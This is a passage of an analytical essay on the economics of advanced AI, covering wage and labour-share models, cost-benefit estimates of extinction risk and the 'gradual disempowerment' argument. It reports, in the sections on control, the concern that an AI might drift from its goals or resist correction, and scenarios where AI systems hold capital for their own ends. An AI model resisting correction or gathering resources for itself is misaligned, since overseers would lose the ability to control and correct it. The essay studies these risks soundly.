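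Acemoglu chose his inputs before today's agents existed, but he has hardly changed his forecast. In the July essay he expects AI to fully replace less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years, very close to the 4.6 per cent from multiplying the first two inputs of the 2024 paper. He notes that several studies found no significant rise in productivity at firms that adopted AI. That was a reasonable summary of the statistics, but he gives little weight to how quickly the models have improved.

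Even with a forecast this low, Acemoglu is worried, because he thinks companies are building the wrong kind of AI. By pursuing full automation, they may put people out of work for tiny gains and neglect tools that would make workers better at their jobs, such as a system that predicts which lessons a teacher's pupils will struggle with. He proposes taxing labour and capital at the same rate, so that the tax system stops rewarding firms for replacing people. He would also subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and create a market for high-quality data from experts.

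In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu calls AI potentially "very important and transformative", though he doubts that the labs are heading for superintelligence. His concern is as much political as economic, since he argues that AI's potential importance is a reason for democratic institutions to decide its direction, rather than experts and regulators alone.

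### An hour of work for 50 cents

Acemoglu's method suits AI that takes over part of existing work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all of that work. Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually replicate every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work, because computers can control machines. Restrepo also assumes that the amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

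Suppose that 50 cents' worth of computing can replicate an hour of an accountant's work. No employer will pay the accountant more than 50 cents for that hour. But employers have no reason to turn the accountant away at that wage, because an hour of human work frees computing that can earn 50 cents elsewhere. In a competitive market, the wage therefore settles at 50 cents. The accountant's pay, which reflected the scarcity of accountants before AGI, now depends on the price of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo concludes that AGI makes people's work replicable at a price but does not make people redundant.

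Once computers can do every essential task, total output in the simplest version of the model becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount of computing it would take to replicate all human work, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Before AGI, people and machines need each other, and more machines make each worker more valuable. In this formula they are simply added together. The labour share is H ÷ (Q + H), and since Q grows for ever while H doesn't, it falls towards zero.

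In a hypothetical town, people work 2 million hours a year at 50 cents an hour and earn $1 million. The town's computers produce another $9 million, so the labour share is 10 per cent. If computing grows tenfold and wages stay the same, the computers produce $90 million, the workers still earn $1 million, and their share falls to 1.1 per cent. Another tenfold increase, again with no change in wages, brings it to 0.1 per cent.

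Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live theatre is probably supplementary. All bottleneck work is eventually automated. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages stay low, because if actors came to cost more than the computing that could replace them, someone would replace them.

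Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much in total as they did before AGI, which sounds incompatible with 50 cents an hour. He reasons that they could always set up a zone without AGI and keep producing for one another in the old way, and that they would leave if the whole AGI economy offered them less than that. But the result is about total earnings, so a particular accountant could still be ruined, even though all workers could not be ruined at once.

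This neat argument has a weakness, which Restrepo acknowledges, in assuming that people and computing are the only scarce things. If the old way of life also needs land and energy, the people in the zone have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land would still rise combined, but tenants receive no income from land and could still be worse off. The comparison is also with an economy that has no computing at all, so the floor it sets under total wages might be far below what workers earn today.

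Other economists do find such a fall. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, summarises simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In these simulations, if AI automates everything within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 per cent a year and wages fall by about 85 per cent. Labour is scarce and well paid until automation passes a certain threshold. After that, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what capital would earn for doing the same job.

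The claim that "the labour share converges to zero" describes where the economy is heading if the assumptions hold, not what will happen by a particular date such as 2030. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, all existing computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and computing would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. But AI may need far less computing than a brain does for the same task, so the gap could close much sooner than that suggests.

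How the transition affects workers also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing, wages adjust gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough suddenly affects a particular occupation. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn high pay for a while, then lose it all at once.

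In Restrepo's AGI world, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing, so his remedies redistribute it. A government could tax the owners to fund a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource like land and distribute the returns. The result could closely resemble the dividend society described earlier. Restrepo sees a loss there too, one of purpose. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed".

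### Why institutions might set the pace

Restrepo assumes that firms automate a task as soon as doing so is profitable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that real organisations are much slower. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do.

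Kapoor and colleagues place opinions about AI on a chart with two axes. One shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second, and believe that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief, which is why they concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner want to protect existing professions and rules from AI, and they understand the obstacles very well because they rely on them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people in the neglected corner, taking both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

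Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A sceptic answers that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the facts but treat them as a starting point. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them more dangerous, and how much testing computers could simulate. They think institutions provide stability in a turbulent period and still need serious reform.

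They also doubt that capability is advancing evenly. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

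If institutions do set the pace, the economic framing gains a good deal. Societies would have time to notice harm and correct it.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, argues in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, that slow adoption of AI would only delay an economic boom by a few years. He assumes AI that can do everything any person can do, in numbers that double every year, so that the economy's potential output eventually doubles every year too. After five years of this doubling, potential output is 32 times what it was. Even if adoption is so slow that it closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, closing that share of such a large gap is enough to double the economy.

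The calculation is correct, but its starting assumption largely determines the conclusion. Cunningham acknowledges that if human work still limits production anywhere, the world hasn't reached AGI as he defines it. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about the period before that, when a hospital with a brilliant AI still needs patients, nurses and permission. Karger and colleagues' survey suggests that the two sides disagree about more than how long this earlier period will last. Most of the disagreement among the experts surveyed was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would come.

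Organisational delay protects people only from uses of AI that an organisation has to approve. A hospital's purchasing committee can delay a diagnostic system for years, but it can't stop a criminal from using AI to break into the hospital's records. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by calling for many kinds of defence, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected of these defences.

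### Do the models assume an ordinary world?

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the more basic complaint that the trouble with economic models lies in what economists take for granted. These models reduce a very complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks economists usually get the mathematics right, but many of their assumptions are so safe in a human economy that nobody writes them down.

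Treating AI risk as economic assumes, among other things, that people have reasonably stable preferences of their own. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by pressure but often just by explaining things or offering something new. AI systems far more capable than adults might be able to change what adults want in the same way. If AI shapes what people want, the fact that they got what they wanted no longer shows that they are better off.

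Economists also tend to assume that somebody enforces property rights. A person's ownership of shares or a house often depends on a database entry and a state willing and able to defend it. Many governments in history have been unwilling or unable to do so. The workers Restrepo describes can live on a dividend from computing, or retreat to a zone without AGI, only if whoever holds power lets them keep what they have.

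To model a market, economists need to count its participants, because a market with one seller behaves differently from a market with a hundred. But a developer can copy an AI system, split it into different versions or run a thousand instances at once, and it isn't clear whether the result is one competitor or many. AI also blurs the distinction between capital and labour. People build and own capital, while workers make decisions, learn new tasks and can't be bought outright. AI systems can be owned and mass-produced like capital, but they also learn and make decisions like workers. Kulveit points out that slave economies had already blurred this distinction.

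Finally, the models assume that people consume what the economy produces and that profits go to people who spend them. If AI systems came to own capital and use it for their own ends, output could grow greatly without any of it reaching people.

### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Many economists expect people to keep useful work even if AI is better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour from her clients and types twice as fast as her secretary. She should still employ him, because her time is limited and every hour she spends typing costs her $200 in fees. An hour of his typing saves her half an hour, so it is worth up to $100 to her.

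Now suppose she can start up a copy of herself for $1 an hour. The copy can do the typing, so typing no longer takes her away from her clients. The copy types in half an hour what the secretary types in an hour, so his hour is worth at most 50 cents to her. Comparative advantage still holds, and she should still hire him if his wage is low enough, but he can't live on that wage.

Kulveit goes further, arguing that the theory would remain literally true even if the price of human labour fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. In practice such a worker would earn nothing, because dealing with someone so slow would cost more than the work was worth. Similarly, hardly anyone employs five-year-olds, although they can do some useful things.

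Restrepo reaches much the same conclusion by a different route. In his model, if computers and people each stuck to their own speciality, computer output would keep growing while human output stood still, making the economy lopsided. Computers therefore have to move into the people's speciality as well. He qualifies Kulveit's point in one respect. Copies are not free as long as chips and electricity are scarce, so the value of human work stays above zero. That value depends on the cost of computing, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that it will be enough to live on.

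### How much of the economics survives?

To show how quickly uncertainty compounds across hidden assumptions, Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten of them, each 60 per cent likely to be true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent.

The ten assumptions probably aren't independent. If states keep control of AI and enforce the law, property rights are likely to hold, and AI systems are likely not to own capital or consume for themselves. If states fail at this, several assumptions fail together. If all ten held or failed together, the chance that they all held would be 60 per cent. If they formed three independent groups, it would be about 22 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities can also overstate the chance, because some assumptions exclude each other. Kulveit's example is the economist who treats AI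 as capital that anyone can replicate and then relies on comparative advantage, which protects wages only when workers are hard to replicate. The assumptions behind such an analysis are much less likely to all hold than multiplication would suggest.

The forecasts of rapid growth and a falling labour share seem to hold even if most of the assumptions on Kulveit's list are false. If AI systems consume part of what they produce, output still grows. If they reshape human preferences, or if nobody can say how many there are, wages still make up a shrinking part of income. Some of these changes would make the labour share fall faster.

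Restrepo's finding that workers as a group don't lose, and the hope that a tax on computing could support everyone, both depend on secure property rights and a government that answers to people. The critique therefore weakens economists' reasons for thinking that people would come through the disruption well much more than it weakens their descriptions of it.

Kulveit also seems unfairly harsh on Acemoglu. He names *The simple macroeconomics of AI* as a leading example of the problem and gives its central assumptions about a one in a thousand chance of holding. But Acemoglu was forecasting ten years of fairly limited AI, and for that purpose it is sensible to assume that courts will still enforce contracts. His forecast is vulnerable because its inputs may be far too low. Kulveit's objections apply more strongly to Restrepo's chapter, which describes the distant future and still relies on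 competitive markets.

Kulveit names Anton Korinek as the main example of a prominent economist who avoids these mistakes. A 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues shows what Kulveit might have in mind. They state at the outset that they leave out catastrophic risks, political economy and possible financial disruption, though any of these could matter in all of their scenarios. Other economists have put extinction into their equations, but Korinek's team kept to production and work. They did not extend their model beyond 2030 because it doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics.

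## Can cost-benefit analysis weigh a threat to human survival?

Several economists have applied standard economic methods to human extinction and concluded that preventing it deserves far more money than it gets. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when people should stop using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

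Suppose people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Every year of use raises consumption per person by a fraction g, and carries a probability δ of ending the world. Once they stop, the survivors keep their new standard of living for ever. Jones shows that they should stop when

v(c) = g ÷ δ

The left side shows how many years' worth of consumption one year of life is worth. Jones calculates it by dividing u(c), the wellbeing that people get from consuming an amount c each, by c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. People gain g from another year of AI, and their expected loss is δ × v(c), the chance of dying multiplied by what they would lose. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the expected loss eventually grows as large as the gain.

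Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year, so v(c) starts at 6. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent a year, growth divided by risk (g ÷ δ) is 10, and people should keep using AI until v(c) reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. People should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. If death counts as zero, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, by Jones's figures. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk of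 extinction.

If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g ÷ δ is only 5. That is already below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, even at γ = 1. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up". A second model avoids them by working out the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in exchange for AI:

| γ | AI brings growth of 10% a year | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings growth of 10% a year and halves the death rate |
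|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In this model, at γ = 2, unlimited wealth hardly changes how much risk is worth taking, because people's utility is already near its upper limit. Longer lives, which a cure for cancer might bring, matter far more. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy to 200 years, and the chance of an extra century gives people a good reason to risk the one they already expect.

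Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates based on individual behaviour put γ above 1, but they call applying such estimates to the survival of the species "uncharted territory". Jones notes that the gamble looks better to the poor, because extra consumption matters more to them. Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide for everyone, and they think such people are unusually willing to take existential risks.

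### A 1 per cent risk at $10 million a life

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, how much should society spend on making it safer? In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from a figure that US agencies use when they set safety rules, about $10 million for each death avoided. This isn't the price of anyone in particular. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the same figure gives

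0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year's income.

The $100,000 is a single sum that covers all the years someone has left, perhaps 40, while the $85,000 comes in again each year, so the comparison doesn't imply that people should spend more than their whole income on AI safety every year. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of income. The $100,000 is also the value of removing the risk completely. A programme that lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be worth only $10,000 a head, and one that didn't work would be worth nothing. Jones calls the calculation "incomplete" for this reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides for a talk. The calculation also can't establish that the risk is 1 per cent.

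Jones's full model adds the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On those assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Jones placed no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

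Even 1 per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), and 15.8 per cent is nearly $5 trillion. It is hard to imagine AI safety researchers spending a hundredth of that well, and nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys. But research need not account for the whole cost. Jones draws a comparison with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by doing less, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Introducing AI more slowly would also mean giving up output. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think the country chose the right amount in the pandemic. In the 2026 slides, he calls a much smaller sum "easy to justify", $100 billion, or a third of 1 per cent of GDP.

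### Is extinction just a very large recession?

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, thinks his profession has largely neglected extinction. In his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, available from the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he argues that extinction differs from a large negative shock because it ends all future welfare. He adds up people's wellbeing in every future year, giving later years less weight and multiplying each year by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. People can rebuild after a depression lowers wellbeing for some years, but extinction sets every later year to zero and leaves no one to repair the damage.

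Leigh's argument is right about permanence, but the formula alone doesn't make extinction incomparably worse than other losses. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, and with wellbeing steady, everything more than a century away makes up less than 1 per cent of total discounted wellbeing. At that rate, extinction is about as bad as losing the next hundred years. The argument therefore also depends on a lower discount rate.

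Leigh also argues that economies may be better at producing dangerous capabilities than the safeguards to control them. A company that builds a more powerful model keeps much of the profit, but one that invents a better safeguard also protects its rivals, other countries and people not yet born, who pay nothing for it. Governments have weak incentives too, since each can hope that another will pay, and voters rarely reward a minister for preventing a catastrophe.

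*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the point with a model of two companies racing to build AGI. Even a company that fully accounts for its own ruin deploys too early, because it ignores the other company's losses. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion. The leader gains from deploying if success is worth more than about $22 billion, but for the two companies together, success would have to be worth more than $33 billion. "Society" in this calculation is only the two companies, so including everyone else would raise the threshold much further. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap among investors, who each treat the shared risk as fixed.

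These models explain why safeguards would lag behind, but evidence is needed to confirm it. The limited loss-of-control measures in companies' safety policies, described earlier, suggest that safeguards do lag.

### Nobody agrees on the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe these probability estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

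The objection is serious for Jones's first model, where raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none. Experts disagree by far more than that. The estimates Growiec and Prettner collected range from below 0.01 per cent to above 95 per cent.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer, but the argument has some merit. A government that refuses to name a probability must still decide what to do, and in doing so it will treat the risk as either large or small. Jones's thresholds make the task easier, because an official need only judge whether the risk is above a threshold such as 4.9 per cent.

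Expert estimates fall on both sides of that line, so the thresholds can't settle whether to build the technology. They are more useful for judging cheap precautions, which would be worth their cost across much of the disputed range of estimates. But under Jones's other baseline assumptions, a risk of 0.1 per cent would justify no spending. A measure much more effective than he assumes could still be worth its cost at that level of risk.

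### Very large losses can swamp the sum

About 100 billion people have lived so far, and Leigh cites an estimate that future people could outnumber them by a billion billion to one. If each future life were valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would be worth a trillion dollars. No hospital could produce a benefit that large, yet people could claim such a tiny reduction in risk for almost any project.

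Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that this kind of argument goes too far. Democracies can't use it to guide policy, because it would have governments impose extreme costs on people alive today. They also consider it unnecessary, since standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's results support this for AI. Adding one future generation the same size as the present population raises the baseline to an enormous but finite 29.5 per cent of GDP, from 15.8 per cent.

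Leaving out future people makes the calculation manageable, but it ignores much of what sets extinction apart from other disasters. If only the living count, a plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be 99 per cent as bad as extinction, even though the survivors could start again. Jones acknowledges a related problem. In his model, the certain death of 10 per cent of the population is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, but many people feel that the second is worse.

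Very large gains can also dominate the calculation. At γ = 1 or below, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

### Discounting shrinks future lives

Economists often discount the future by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Leigh observes that at 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus counts for more than all 8 billion people alive today. He argues that such rates make sense for comparing income or consumption over time but are poorly suited to valuing the survival of future generations. People who expect their descendants to be richer can reasonably value an extra dollar less in the future, but that doesn't justify valuing their descendants' lives less.

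The dispute matters less if the danger is close, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill in the next ten or twenty years are already alive. The case for spending to protect them doesn't depend on how much anyone values the lives of people in 2500.

A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, either. In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91 per cent figure is extreme because it assumes a discount rate so close to zero that halving the death rate makes the future about eleven times as valuable. Still, it shows that concern for future people can be an argument for accepting a greater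 risk to their existence.

### What is control worth?

In Jones's models, people gain only by consuming more or living longer. The dividend society described earlier, where everyone is rich and nobody has any influence, would therefore count as a great success.

Growiec and Prettner come closer to putting a value on human control, since they class permanent disempowerment as "doom" along with extinction. But in their best outcome, an AI whose goals suit people already makes the important decisions, and people can't interfere. Wellbeing in their equations depends on consumption, so losing control does not in itself reduce it.

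An economist could answer that control is valuable as insurance. Growiec and Prettner themselves worry that an AI with good goals might drift away from those goals, or resist correction when people discover that its original goals were mistaken. The power to correct the AI is then worth at least the harm that correction would prevent. Anyone who could estimate the chance of such a failure could value that power as they would any other precaution.

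Treating human control as insurance against AI errors leaves out the value some people place on governing themselves even if the AI never makes a mistake. Economists estimate this kind of value by asking people what they would pay, for example, to protect a wilderness they will never visit. They could ask the same about keeping control of AI, but few respondents would know what price to put on giving up every future vote. Cost-benefit analysis also requires a probability of losing control. The survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites asked about human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the same question, so the answers can't show how likely the researchers thought it was that people would survive but lose control.

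## Could job displacement by itself cost humans control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI took nearly everyone's job, people would lose power as well as income. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or plotting. Kulveit also made the complaints about economic models discussed earlier.

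The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states shape people's lives, and on the whole they give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without meaning to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
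4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If all this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and eventually they might not be able to feed themselves.

### Why economies and states serve people

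Most economic activity consists of people working for other people. US consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, logistics workers and baristas help to supply, mostly for their own gain. The customer can buy it because someone pays for her work. Nobody designed this system to meet her needs, but it does so as long as her work has economic value.

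The two percentages don't prove that work makes an economy responsive to people. Cafés serve pensioners and shareholders as readily as they serve workers. Consumer spending could stay at 70 per cent after wages collapsed if people had another source of income that nobody could take away.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who saw this need as a key reason why states became more responsive to their people. States had reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted motivated armies. Even dictators need people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse orders.

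Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, using a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was easier to get, and once large armies of ordinary men carried iron weapons, power spread out and economic inequality fell.

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has worked in a similar way. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation even without a healthy human community to sustain it.

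The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but asks when humans were ever in control. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, makes the narrower point that the argument relies on today's institutions being responsive enough for people to correct them. If that estimate is wrong, every conclusion based on it should be reconsidered.

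Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't think present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. They need only the weaker claim that institutions treat people better than they would if people were of no use to them. This claim is easy to believe, but it's much harder to say how large the difference is, and the rest of the argument depends on it being large.

### Following the money

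The most concrete version of the argument concerns taxation. As firms replace workers with AI, wages shrink and profits grow, so the government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that own or use AI. A government that no longer depends on taxing its citizens' work has less reason to educate them or listen to them. By the time citizens want to reverse the change, they can't force it by striking, because nobody needs their labour, or by rebelling, because automated soldiers won't switch to their side.

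| Link in the chain | Historical support | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with AI | Machines have often replaced people at particular tasks | AI will do nearly all work, including any new kinds |
| Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Oil states already get much of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work | Governments will manage to tax AI profits |
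| The state depends less on citizens and neglects them | Some oil states have done this, but others haven't | Established democracies would do it too |
| Citizens lose the leverage to reverse the change | None that is close, since every past government needed human soldiers and officials | Almost all of it |

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports mixed evidence from aggregate figures on whether firms are replacing workers yet, which fits the conflicting studies of young workers described earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI systems working alone. Until then, firms would still need people, though perhaps fewer of them.

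Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect job displacement to reinforce itself. An employer who hires a person must follow minimum-wage laws and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few equivalent rules apply to an AI system. Students may also stop training for work that they expect AI to do. Firms would then find fewer skilled people to hire and would turn to AI sooner.

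The shift in tax revenue is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a government collects 60 from taxes on pay, 12 from taxes on profits and 28 from everything else. If pay halves, profits grow tenfold and nothing else changes, it collects 30 from pay and 120 from profits. Its total revenue rises from 100 to 178, while the workers' share falls from 60 per cent to 17. The actual result might differ, because companies can move profits abroad, and a government that failed to tax those profits would be short of money.

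Drago and Laine suggest watching what share of a government's revenue comes from each source. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil brings in about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If a diversified economy's public accounts began to look like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would conclude that its government was losing its reason to invest in people.

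*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path from lost jobs to disaster, in which people without work can't afford what they need to survive. That could happen only if governments allowed it, and the argument about taxes gives a reason why they might.

### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine supply most of the historical evidence that a state neglects people it doesn't need. They define the *intelligence curse* as powerful organisations losing the incentive to invest in people once they can get their work done by AI. They named it after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and suffer more poverty than countries with varied economies. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from such a resource. Better schools don't bring it more oil, so it has little financial reason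 to build them.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such states can turn out. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the money.

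Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear they would otherwise lose power. If they are right, people in Oman live well partly because they could threaten revolt. That is worrying because Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make such threats much less credible.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, overstates the resource curse by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Omanis are better described as comfortable but with little say in how their country is run. Oman should be at least as relevant as Equatorial Guinea to anyone who worries about control as well as income.

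Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and the country remains a democracy with one of the highest living standards in the world. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not.

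Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political resource curse may exist only in particular places, or only since the oil price rise of the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while industrialising partly on resource revenue. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

All this is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives. But Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and its oil industry, army and civil service all need Norwegians. No oil state is an example of how a government behaves when it needs hardly anyone. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because governments would need so few people, and because AI doesn't run out, so governments would have no reason to prepare for a time without it.

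### Could people live on capital?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would keep economic power because they would still own the factories and data centres. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them would probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving little to save. Governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 per cent and give the revenue to people. AI advisers could invest for anyone who didn't know how.

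The objection is a good answer to the claim that humanity would lose its economic power. But the critic concedes that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so the objection gives little reassurance to people without savings.

Kulveit replied that capital is hard to hold on to when the economy is changing quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. One of his co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser.

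Kulveit also argued that people who live on investments depend on the state more than workers do, because they need it to protect their property. The critic asked why, since savings already depend on the law. The co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, because a job gives people something to fall back on if they lose their investments.

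### Could voters simply redistribute the money?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the worry that such corporations would control much of the economy. It answers that humans would still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could tax what AI earns and give the money to people who lose their jobs. The tax might do less economic damage than a tax on people, because AI systems, unlike people, may not choose leisure over work.

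Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments now depend on citizens for much of their money. If a government taxed AI and used the revenue to pay everyone an income, that dependence would be reversed. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring the results. Drago and Laine add that a country with a generous income scheme might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

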